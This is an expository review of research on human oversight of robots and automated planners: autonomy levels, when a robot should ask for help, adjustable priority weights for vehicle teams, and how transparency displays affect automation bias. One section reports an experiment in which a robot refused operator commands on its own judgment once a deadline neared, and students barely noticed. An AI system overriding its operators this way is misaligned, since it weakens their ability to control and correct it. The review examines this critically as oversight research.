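| Mode | What the operator does | What the robot does | Tolerance of neglect |
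|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers with a joystick | Resists steering into obstacles | Very low |
| Waypoints | Places points and arrows on a map | Finds its way between them | Good until the points run out |
| Goal-biased | Marks areas to seek or avoid | Wanders, taking the marks into account | Fairly high |
| Fully autonomous | Nothing | Wanders and maps its surroundings | High |

Even in teleoperation, the robot has some autonomy. It treats joystick input as a preference to weigh against the risk of a collision, but follows that input if the operator persists for long enough.

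Goodrich and colleagues chose these modes with the operator's attention in mind. A robot usually becomes less effective when its operator turns to another one. A teleoperated robot can do the most while someone is steering it but almost nothing once they look away, whereas a fully autonomous robot does less useful work but keeps doing it. The researchers compare this neglect to a communication delay, because in both cases the robot has to operate for a while without new instructions. By this reasoning, the right level of autonomy depends on how capable the robot is and how many other robots the operator has to look after.

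Goodrich and colleagues had not yet tested these expectations. They planned to have people drive a robot around the top floor of their building while repeatedly subtracting seven from 3,653, to see how well the robot performed with a distracted operator.

Their curves also describe only how neglect affects the robot. An operator who returns after ten minutes must first work out what the robot has been doing. Reinmund and colleagues cite a related problem called the "automation conundrum", in which operators of more reliable automation are less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over. A high autonomy setting might therefore work well for weeks but leave the operator poorly prepared when it fails.

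People also choose a level of autonomy for reasons other than performance. Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals who work on space robots for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. One said their company let people abort the robot's operations to increase trust in the system, even though aborting at the wrong time could make things more dangerous.

### Robots that change their own level

Schermerhorn and Scheutz tested a robot that could take over when time ran short. Ten students each led an imaginary space mission with a simulated robot that they believed was real and in another room. The student searched for boxes representing rocks and "measured" them by multiplying two-digit numbers. Meanwhile, the robot had to find a spot with good reception and transmit the results within four minutes, or the mission failed.

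Each student did three runs with a robot that only followed orders and three with one that could also act on its own. The second robot gave every goal a priority, which was the goal's importance multiplied by its urgency. Obeying commands had a constant priority of 600 (an importance of 1,200 and an urgency of 0.5). Transmitting the data had an importance of 1,600, and its urgency rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the four minutes. Its priority therefore passed 600 when

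1,600 × 0.46 × t/240 = 600

which gives t ≈ 196 seconds. From then on, the robot would start transmitting without an order. It would also start looking for a good spot by itself after 150 seconds. If it refused a command, it explained why, for example that it could not stop because it was looking for a place to transmit.

| Average per student, over three runs | Followed orders only | Could act alone |
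|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| "Helpful" (1 to 9) | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The autonomous robot transmitted far more often and needed about a third fewer commands. Students did not complete more measurements with it. They got more measurements right, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

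The disobedience ratings are the most interesting result for oversight. Nine of the ten students gave the autonomous robot commands that it refused, yet they rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always obeyed. Schermerhorn and Scheutz take this to mean that people accept disobedience when it helps the team. That may be right, but the students may also have barely noticed the refusals while doing sums, and an operator who doesn't notice a refusal can't judge whether it was justified.

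In this experiment, the robot was nearly always right to refuse, because the mission failed without a transmission. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further study of "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's independent decisions would harm the mission. That study would be a much better test of whether operators can tell when to reduce the robot's autonomy.

### Variable autonomy in care homes

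There is little evidence on how robots with *variable autonomy*, meaning robots whose level of autonomy changes during use, would work in care homes. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on these robots from 2010 to 2021. Most of the studies took place in simulations or artificial settings, and they found no qualitative evidence about people's experiences. They warn that too much or too little autonomy could lead to missed medication or a loss of independence.

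Ramirez-Nethersole (2026) followed a mobile robot called Temi through its first seven weeks in a nursing home near Barcelona, with 30 participating residents. Temi was supposed to move around by itself, hold conversations and give reminders, but it needed frequent adjustment and help, often from a care worker, and ended up mostly switched off at the back of the room. A dashboard could have shown Temi as highly autonomous while it was adding to the staff's work.

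Giving care workers more control over a robot seems to make them use it more. *Making Robots Usable* (Manavi, Carros and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone app developed over two years with 23 participants from four care facilities. Care workers used the app to control a humanoid robot called Pepper. Unlike a dial for autonomy, it also let them program what the robot should do for a particular resident, without writing code. The paper reports that this made the robot seem more useful and increased its use.

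### When should a robot ask?

A setting for autonomy is easier to understand if it controls one decision, such as when the robot interrupts someone with a question. The following illustration uses made-up numbers. Suppose a wrong action costs ten minutes and an interruption costs one, and the person always gives the right answer. If the robot's chance of error is p, acting alone costs 10p minutes on average and asking costs 1. The robot should therefore ask when

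10p > 1, or p > 10%

Now suppose the operator turns up the autonomy dial, and the software responds by counting each interruption as three lost minutes instead of one. The robot then asks only when 10p > 3, or when the chance of error is above 30 percent. At a 25 percent chance of error, it now acts alone and loses 2.5 minutes on average, when a question would have taken one. This is still the right choice if the operator is so busy that an interruption really does waste three minutes. But if the operator only wanted fewer trivial questions, the new setting wastes time.

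The threshold's effect also depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own chance of error. If the robot reports half the true chance, a 10 percent setting acts like a 20 percent one.

| Cost assigned to an interruption | Robot's estimate of its error | Threshold on the dashboard | True chance of error above which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | correct | 10% | 10% |
| 3 minutes | correct | 30% | 30% |
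| 1 minute | half the truth | 10% | 20% |
| 3 minutes | half the truth | 30% | 60% |

In the last row, the robot acts alone even when it is more likely to be wrong than right. The operator would see only a 30 percent threshold and a robot that rarely asks, and might conclude that the robot is competent.

The dashboard can help operators spot inaccurate estimates by comparing them with the robot's record. If a robot reports a 10 percent chance of error for each of 100 actions and gets 20 of them wrong, its error estimates are too low. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) includes a display that shows the robot's estimated success at putting a can in a basket (three times out of five) next to its record on a similar task (seven out of ten). The display also describes how the robot might fail. A record on the same task would be a better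 comparison.

One threshold also can't suit every kind of mistake. If an error would waste an hour, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1.7 percent. If it might hand over the wrong medicine, the harm can't be measured in minutes. A dashboard could let the operator set a separate penalty for each type of mistake, or require the robot to ask before certain actions, however confident it is.

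### Choosing a success rate

The user can choose how often the robot should succeed instead of assigning costs, and the software can work out when the robot needs to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach, called KnowNo, for robots that plan with a language model.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question asking which option is right, and the software records the probability the model gives to each.

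These probabilities may be badly wrong, so the software corrects for this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400. For each example, the software looks up the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It then sets a cut-off low enough to keep the correct option in the required share of cases. If the user wants 85 percent success, and the model gave the correct option at least 0.2 in 85 percent of the examples, the cut-off is about 0.2. (The exact method sets it slightly lower to allow for the limited number of examples.)

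In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl gets 0.9 and nothing else reaches 0.2, the robot chooses the plastic bowl without asking. As long as the robot keeps the correct option at least 85 percent of the time, and the person always picks it when asked, the robot chooses correctly at least that often.

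Ren and colleagues tested this on two real robots, among other set-ups:

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Completed without any help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 92% of trials |
| Kitchen jobs | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of trials |

The plans met both targets, but the robots needed a lot of help. An operator with several such robots would have to answer questions about most of their tasks. The number of questions also depends on the language model. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content, the plans still met the 85 percent target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86 percent of cases. Current models are much better, so robots using them would probably ask less often.

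A target also treats all failures alike. A robot that picks the wrong snack 15 percent of the time meets the same target as one that microwaves metal 15 percent of the time.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the examples, so if the robot moves from an office kitchen to a nursing home, someone should collect new examples. This is manageable, since labelling 400 took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that the guarantee is an average over cases. If three quarters of a robot's tasks are easy and it succeeds at 95 percent of them, it can succeed at only 55 percent of the hard ones and still average 85 percent.

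KnowNo also relies on a correct description of the scene in words. If the camera software misses the plastic bowl, the language model may keep only one option, and the robot may put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. This is the same weakness as the missing boxes on the delivery robot's map, and a higher target would not fix it.

Ren and colleagues also assumed that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. In the kitchen, 87 percent of the plans were correct but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks, below the 85 percent target. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) address this by checking what the robot can do. Their software generates ten possible movement sequences, predicts how each would turn out and describes the results in words. It then applies conformal prediction to these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If one description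 remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and it later learns from the correction.

With a target of 85 percent, asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by about 15 percentage points, or three more successes in 20 trials. People also intervened less. When the robot was moving a cup, they stepped in during 6 percent of time steps, compared with 10 percent when they decided for themselves when to intervene. For the harder task of inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5 and 6 percent. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step, which greatly understates the time an operator with other robots to watch would need to read and answer it.

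The guarantee now also requires the predicted descriptions to match what the movements would really do. The software also needs recalibrating whenever the robot learns from corrections, because this changes how it moves. Without recalibration, the dashboard would still show a target of 85 percent, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

Surgeons may need a robot that can recognise when an instruction is unclear. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) also uses conformal prediction. Of 60 ambiguous requests, the system interpreted 35 correctly, flagged 16 as uncertain and failed on the other 9. The flagged requests would take some of a surgeon's time, but the 9 failures are more worrying because the system did not flag them.

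Finally, KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people answer correctly. If a robot asks about two thirds of its tasks and the operator gets one answer in ten wrong, the robot's success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points. Wrong answers also make asking worthwhile less often. In the ten-minute illustration, if 5 percent of answers are wrong, asking loses 1.5 minutes on average and the threshold for asking rises from 10 to 15 percent.

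*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) looks for questions that are both informative and easy to answer. Easier questions should reduce honest mistakes, but they may help less when an operator clicks the first option to clear a queue. The software could check for this by changing the order of the options and occasionally asking a question whose answer is already known.

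## Experiments in which operators changed a robot team's priorities

Operators who supervise several vehicles at once have little time to study a display or experiment with sliders. Clare and colleagues tested whether being able to change the weights helps under this time pressure. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles (a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone) in two 20-minute missions.

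Each mission had ten hidden targets, all slow-moving tanks and boats. The vehicles had to find and track them, and the armed drone could destroy hostile ones. Only the operator could identify a target or approve a missile launch. An automated planner did most of the scheduling by auctioning tasks to the vehicles. Each vehicle bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder won. When the planner found a schedule at least 5 percent better than the current one, a button flashed. The operator could then open a planning screen and accept, reject or modify the new schedule.

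The three groups of ten had different versions of this screen. The *fixed* group could not change how the planner scored schedules. The *single-priority* group could choose one of five priorities, and the *combination* group could tick as many as they liked. The priorities were covering unsearched areas, carrying out searches the operator requested, tracking known targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

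Priorities the operator chose had a weight of 1, and the others had a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 unless the operator chose it. This kept the planner from scheduling attacks without permission. Clare and colleagues used on/off choices because people who adjust a number from a starting value often don't move it far enough.

In one mission, the instructions were to track all targets and destroy the hostile ones throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

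| Starting at | Main instruction | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Search as much area as possible for new targets | Tracking has low priority; destroy nothing |
| 5 minutes | Search the two southern quarters of the map | Track known targets second; destroy nothing |
| 10 minutes | Track all targets closely | Save fuel second; destroy hostile targets third |
| 15 minutes | Destroy all hostile targets | None |

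Operators could not fully express these instructions with either control. At ten minutes, for example, an operator in the combination group could tick tracking, fuel and destruction, but all three would have the same weight. Three of the 20 people with adjustable priorities also noticed that the planner seemed to favour some ticked priorities over others. As in the two-route example, equal weights may not have produced equal influence.

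### How the three groups performed

The table shows averages over both missions, except where it names one of them.

| Measure | Fixed | Single priority | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Targets found | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Time that known targets were tracked | 89% | 85% | 90% |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing instructions | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
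| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Unknown targets relabelled correctly | 43% | 70% | 78% |
| Own performance (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Changes to priorities per mission | none possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| People who broke the ban on destroying targets | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the total number of targets they found or how long they tracked the targets. They were about equally satisfied with the planner's schedules.

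The single-priority group found more targets in the first five minutes, when the instructions had one clear goal. The combination group could have given the planner the same weights by ticking only area coverage, so the difference came from how people used the controls. Clare and colleagues suggest that having to choose one priority kept the schedules focused on it.

Being limited to one priority became a burden when the instructions had several goals. People in the single-priority group changed the setting about every 42 seconds on average, compared with every 97 seconds in the combination group. Four of the ten people in the single-priority group complained about the limit in writing.

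This group also included the only three people who destroyed a target during the ban. To do this, they had to make destruction their priority and then approve the launch. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes made such mistakes more likely. That is plausible, but with only three people, chance alone would put them all in the same group about 9 percent of the time.

### Awareness and confidence

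The differences in situation awareness are the best evidence that adjustable priorities did more than make people feel in charge. Clare and colleagues measured awareness by sending operators questions about the mission and intelligence reports that should have led them to relabel unknown targets as friendly or hostile. The combination group did significantly better than the fixed group on both measures, while the single-priority group did better than the fixed group only at relabelling.

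Operators with adjustable priorities also sometimes had more attention to spare. Almost four minutes into the mission with changing instructions, they took about 9 seconds to answer a question, compared with 22 seconds for the fixed group. The extra control did not make them measurably busier, and all three groups were busy for less than half of the mission. Clare, Maere and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, also found that operators limited their workload by regulating how they switched between tasks.

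Clare and colleagues attribute the better awareness to operators being more actively involved in managing the mission's goals. But thinking about priorities might keep people alert even if their choices had no effect on the vehicles. If so, the same five tick boxes could have improved awareness just as much without being connected to anything. The experiment had no group with disconnected tick boxes, so it shows that the working ones helped operators pay attention, but not that operators' choices had to affect the vehicles for this to happen.

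The ratings fit a placebo effect better. The combination group rated their own performance and confidence highest but did not achieve significantly better results. If the control had given them schedules closer to what they wanted, they should also have been more satisfied with those schedules, but they were not. One person in this group complained that much of the planner's decision-making was hidden and wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

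The evidence for greater confidence is also statistically stronger than the evidence for better awareness. The mission with changing instructions included only two questions about the mission, so one more wrong answer would have lowered a group's score by 5 percentage points. The tests of awareness and of the ratings treated the 60 missions as independent even though each person completed two, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

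The analysis also included about 36 statistical tests, so about two would be expected to give a significant result at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 even if the controls had no effect. A strict correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. At that threshold, the differences in awareness are no longer significant (p = 0.046 for the questions and 0.006 for relabelling), but the difference in self-rated performance still is (p < 0.001). The improvement in awareness may well be real, since the correction is harsh and both measures point in the same direction, but there is stronger evidence that people with the most flexible control thought they had done well.

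A flaw in the interface may have contributed to the fixed group's poor relabelling. During the ban on destroying targets, their planner kept proposing attacks. The button for refusing an attack also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown. All ten people pressed it at least once, and many never changed the label back. However, the fixed group also did worse in the mission with constant instructions, which had no ban. They relabelled 40 percent of unknown targets correctly, compared with 63 percent for the single-priority group and 65 percent for the combination group.

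Most of the participants were students, with an average age of 21, and only one had served in the military. Clare and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same simulator in which military experience made no difference to performance. The tutorial and practice took only about 45 minutes, which may be a more important limitation. Someone who has used a planner for months knows much about how it behaves and may need a control less to stay involved.

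### Did operators only correct poor defaults?

Clare and colleagues leave open whether participants simply set better weights than the designers had. If so, the designers could get the same benefit by changing the weights, without giving operators a control.

Comparing the groups cannot settle this, because the fixed group's planner had a different objective. It tried to assign as many tasks as possible, favouring important ones, and to get vehicles to their tasks quickly. The five adjustable priorities, however, were chosen to match the measures used to score the missions. The other two groups therefore had both a control for adjusting priorities and a planner better suited to the test.

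The results for each mission separately suggest that poor defaults did matter:

| Targets found, out of 10 | Fixed | Single priority | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant instructions | 7.2 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Changing instructions | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

The fixed group fell behind in the first mission, where the priorities never changed, rather than in the second, where they did. They also destroyed fewer hostile targets in the first mission, at 2.7 out of 5 compared with 3.5 and 3.4 in the other groups. Poor default weights would produce these results, but they are not what we would expect if the control mainly helped operators keep up with changing priorities. In the second mission, the more specific instructions may have helped the fixed group compensate, for example by specifying when and where to request searches.

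These figures are only weak evidence, because the targets were in different places in the two missions and the groups did not differ significantly in the number of targets found over both missions together (p = 0.165). However, with ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in performance, so this result does not show that the control had no effect.

The usage data also give little sign that changing priorities more often improved results. A regression on the 20 people with adjustable priorities predicted 1.2 percentage points more area coverage for each additional change, but 38.2 points less for each additional change per visit to the planning screen. For someone who visits the screen 30 times, roughly the average, making one more change on each visit would add 36 points for the 30 extra changes and subtract 38 for the higher rate, so the two effects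 almost cancel out.

In this model, coverage rises when an operator visits the screen more often but makes the same number of changes per visit. Ten more visits, with one change every two visits, would add 6 points. Replanning often therefore seems to have been more useful than changing priorities often, although a correlation in such a small group cannot show that either caused better coverage.

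A better test would add a fourth group whose planner used the same five priorities, but with software setting them whenever the instructions changed. If operators with tick boxes did no better than this group, the benefit would come from having suitable weights rather than from letting people choose them.

There is better evidence that operators can improve on a planner in other ways. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes an experiment with the same simulator in which operators guided the planner by deciding where to search and which tasks to include in the schedule. Their guidance improved the team's performance by up to 50 percent, but it did not significantly improve tasks that needed fast and precise calculation.

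This helped because each vehicle planned only four points ahead and could overlook a distant area where targets might be hiding. Planning was limited to four points because the computing time for a search path grows exponentially with its length. An operator could see the unsearched area on the map and request a search there. All three of Clare and colleagues' groups could do this too, which may be one reason why adjustable priorities added so little to their results.

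### Operators with aims of their own

An earlier experiment suggests that adjustable weights can even make plans worse, at least by the stated measures. Forest and colleagues (2007) asked six people to plan missions for several unmanned aircraft. Some versions of the interface let them adjust the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to hit valuable targets and keep the mission short.

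Clare and colleagues report that the best plans on those two measures came from an interface without adjustable weights. Yet people gave the highest rating to the interface that gave them the most control over the weights, and they trusted its solutions more. Choosing an interface by these ratings would have led to worse plans by the mission's standards.

The defence of the adjustable interface is that its users were pursuing aims the two measures left out. In discussions afterwards, participants confirmed that they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than target value and time. A plan that skips a valuable target because the aircraft would probably be shot down scores lower but is not necessarily worse. The interface also gave risk a weight, which encouraged people to think about it.

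This defence is plausible but would be hard to disprove, because almost any poor plan could serve some aim that nobody measured. Researchers could test it by asking people to state their priorities before planning, then scoring each plan against both the instructions and those priorities. If the adjustable interface produced better plans by people's own priorities, it would have worked as intended. If it produced worse plans by both standards, the high ratings would reflect a feeling of control. Time pressure is unlikely to explain the result, because Forest and colleagues' experiment was much slower than Clare and colleagues' missions. Each search for a plan took 20 to 30 seconds, and the whole process could take 15 minutes.

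Thomer's thesis (2007), which Clare and colleagues cite for the same results, gives a more favourable account. It describes planning software for military aircraft that was designed to help people trust it to the right degree. The design significantly affected trust and the software's performance, and in some cases the quality of the final plans. But it covered the algorithms, controls and displays together, so the improvement cannot be credited to adjustable weights alone.

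People bring their own aims to planning for robot teams. In *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, 16 people planned routes for a team of drones when no plan could satisfy every constraint. They had to decide which constraints to relax, and the type of mission influenced their decisions most. In a search-and-rescue mission, they tried to get medical supplies to as many people as possible, even if this meant sacrificing drones. These plans would have scored poorly on a measure that counted only lost drones, although many people would consider them the right choice.

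Adjustable weights may also save effort without improving the result. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (Cummings and Bruni, 2010) compared three ways of dividing a military planning task between a person and software. In one, the operator chose and ranked the criteria that set the weights for an automatic search, and could then edit the plan by hand. According to Clare and colleagues, people performed about as well with this method as with a more manual one, but needed significantly fewer steps.

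None of the three methods was clearly best across the measures that Cummings and Bruni used. They conclude that the choice should depend on advantages and drawbacks, including the operator's workload. Saving a few steps may not matter much to an operator with one plan to make and plenty of time. It could leave an operator with four vehicles and a flashing button enough attention to notice a mistake, but the task in this experiment did not require decisions within seconds.

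Operators can also learn about trade-offs from predictions. *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions* describes a model that predicts how the settings for a large group of vehicles will affect a mission. According to the study, these predictions helped operators understand the trade-offs between objectives, decide how many vehicles to assign and maintain enough situation awareness to spot anomalies. A good display might therefore give even operators who never change a weight some of the awareness that Clare and colleagues found in the combination group.

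## Whether more information helps operators catch wrong decisions

Good oversight means telling right proposals from wrong ones. An operator can know where every vehicle is and still approve a bad plan. Good oversight also differs from greater trust, because an operator who trusts a robot completely will approve every mistake it makes. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) write in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* that they do not expect trust to rise as a display reveals more. If the robot is unreliable, a good display should lower trust.

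### Scoring an operator's decisions

Suppose two operators each review 100 plans, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong plans rejected | 80% | 50% |
| Share of right plans rejected | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong plans let through | 2 | 5 |
| Right plans rejected | 9 | about 1 |
| Correct decisions | 89 | about 94 |

Operator B makes more correct decisions than Operator A but approves two and a half times as many wrong plans. The percentage of correct decisions is therefore a poor measure of oversight. An operator who approved every plan without looking would be right 90 percent of the time, slightly more often than Operator A.

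*Signal detection theory* separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. It assumes that every plan arouses some suspicion, that wrong plans arouse more on average, and that the operator rejects any plan above a certain threshold. The discrimination score, d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong plans and for right ones, in standard deviations:

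d′ = z(share of wrong plans rejected) − z(share of right plans rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84, 10 percent becomes −1.28 and 1 percent becomes −2.33. Operator A scores 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and Operator B scores 0 + 2.33, or about 2.3. A person who guessed would score 0.

The two operators are about equally good at telling good plans from bad ones, but Operator B needs to be much more suspicious before rejecting one. The average of the two z values, which measures this bias, is −0.22 for Operator A and −1.16 for Operator B. A more negative number means a stronger tendency to accept plans.

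Which operator is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For every 100 plans, Operator A stops three more wrong ones but rejects about eight more right ones. Operator A is therefore better if accepting a wrong plan does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is almost certainly true if the robot might injure someone, but perhaps not if the only risk is a late parcel.

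Chen and colleagues add an outcome that these scores leave out, in which an operator correctly rejects a plan but then changes it to another wrong one. For example, an operator might reject a risky route and then set a trade-off slider so that the robot blocks a corridor for ten minutes.

### Three levels of information

Chen and colleagues' *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model has three levels of information that a display can show. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness in an earlier theory: perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen.

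| Level | What the display shows | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | It is delivering a parcel and plans to take the long corridor |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | Avoiding collisions has a high weight, and the short corridor is cluttered |
| 3 | Predicted results and their uncertainty | Five minutes and 0.2 expected collisions, based on yesterday's map |

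Trade-offs involve both the robot's reasoning (level 2), which includes the weights, and its predictions (level 3), such as the expected time and collisions for each route. A contrastive explanation combines the two, but a display can also show one without the other. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe a planner for defending a military base. The operator can't see the planner's reasoning but can compare its options on a graph of results such as fuel consumption and time to target.

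The levels don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with a simplified version of the base-defence planner. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

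In each set of eight missions, the agent recommended the wrong plan three times because it lacked outside information, such as a change in what the commander wanted. Participants had this information, so they could catch the mistake by noticing that the plan did not account for it.

Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with the amount of information, and neither workload nor response time increased. According to Barnes and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones when they saw the agent's reasons. This is good evidence that they got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, since people who had only become more suspicious would have rejected more of both. The rise in trust is much weaker evidence, because the agent was wrong equally often at every level of information.

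In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Barnes and colleagues report that showing uncertainty improved decisions, most clearly by helping people reject wrong recommendations. But people took longer to decide than when they saw only the first two levels.

Showing uncertainty did not help with every robot. In two experiments with a small robot that accompanies soldiers, adding uncertainty information to the display brought no advantage, although showing the robot's reasons increased trust in one experiment and showing its predictions improved situation awareness in the other. Barnes and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear where and in what format a display should include uncertainty.

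### Automation bias and route advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong (an *error of commission*) or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert (an *error of omission*). People are more likely to trust a machine too much if they are inexperienced or have a heavy workload, or if the machine is usually right.

In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured errors of commission in 60 people who guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching for armed people and answering messages from headquarters. In each of three half-hour missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended six route changes, two of them wrong. Participants always had enough information to make the right choice without the agent.

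One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. Another also saw a reason, such as dense fog on the current route, and a third saw the reason and how long ago it was reported. The table shows averages over all three missions. The discrimination scores are approximate because they come from the group averages.

| Message | Wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | Right advice rejected (out of 12) | d′ | Trust rating |
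|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason | 3.25 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| Reason | 1.14 | 1.05 | 2.2 | 54.4 |
| Reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 61.6 |

People who were shown no explanation accepted more than half of the wrong advice. An explanation of a few words cut this to about a fifth, and people rejected hardly any more of the correct advice. Decisions did not take significantly longer.

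Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Wright and colleagues suggest that knowing the age made the situation ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago may have lifted, and that people responded by deferring to the agent. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analyzed eye movements separately in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*. They conclude that people shown no reason were probably complacent, while those shown the most information were more likely overwhelmed.

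Leaving out the age of a report would be a risky solution. On the delivery robot's dashboard, the age of the map may be the only sign that someone could have put boxes in the corridor since it was made. It would be better to show what the age implies, for example that the collision estimate is unreliable because the map is a day old.

A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the wrong display. The group that accepted wrong advice least often rated RoboLeader lowest for both trust and usability, although the difference in trust was significant only in comparison with the group that also saw the age of the report. Confidence was also a poor guide in Clare and colleagues' experiment.

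Seeing an agent's reasons may help operators only when they have little other information. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares an experiment in which participants had information only about their current route with one in which they also had information about the suggested route. When participants had information about both routes, seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, and individual differences mattered more. The ambiguous extra information still seemed to make people more complacent. An operator who can already see both corridors on camera may therefore gain little from an explanation of why the robot prefers one.

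### A display of weighted trade-offs

The experiment most similar to a trade-off display is in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by Tatasciore and colleagues (2024). They asked 131 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect them. Each mission had weights for these objectives, such as 80, 10 and 10 percent or 45, 45 and 10 percent. Symbols on a map showed conditions, such as rain, that would change a vehicle's figures.

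Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. In half of the missions, the display showed only how heavily the software weighted each objective. In the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated higher on each objective, and bar charts of how the software had adjusted the figures for route conditions.

| | Weights only | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
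| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias (negative = towards accepting) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

(One of the published tables gives the two figures for accepting right advice the wrong way round, but the text and another table confirm the order shown here.)

With the full display, people worked faster, found the task slightly easier and made about four more correct decisions per 100 missions. Nearly all of that gain came from accepting right advice they would otherwise have rejected, rather than from catching wrong advice. They still accepted 27 percent of the wrong advice. The discrimination score rose anyway, because it counts both kinds of improvement.

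The students could have spotted every mistake. When the software failed to account for rain, for example, the map showed a rain symbol but the bar chart did not. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice. A neat chart may also make a recommendation look as though someone has already checked it.

In this experiment, the software used the right priorities but the wrong facts, and showing its calculations barely helped people reject its advice. Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations did help people reject plans, but those plans were based on the wrong priorities. To catch a factual mistake, the operator has to compare the display with the real world, or at least with another source of information.

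Advice may also have improved accuracy less than it seems. In 20 practice missions without any recommendation, the same students chose the right vehicle about 83 percent of the time. With advice, they were right about 82 or 83 percent of the time when the display showed only the weights, and about 86 or 87 percent of the time with the full display. The comparison is rough because the missions were different, but the simpler display's main benefit may have been saving two or three seconds per decision.

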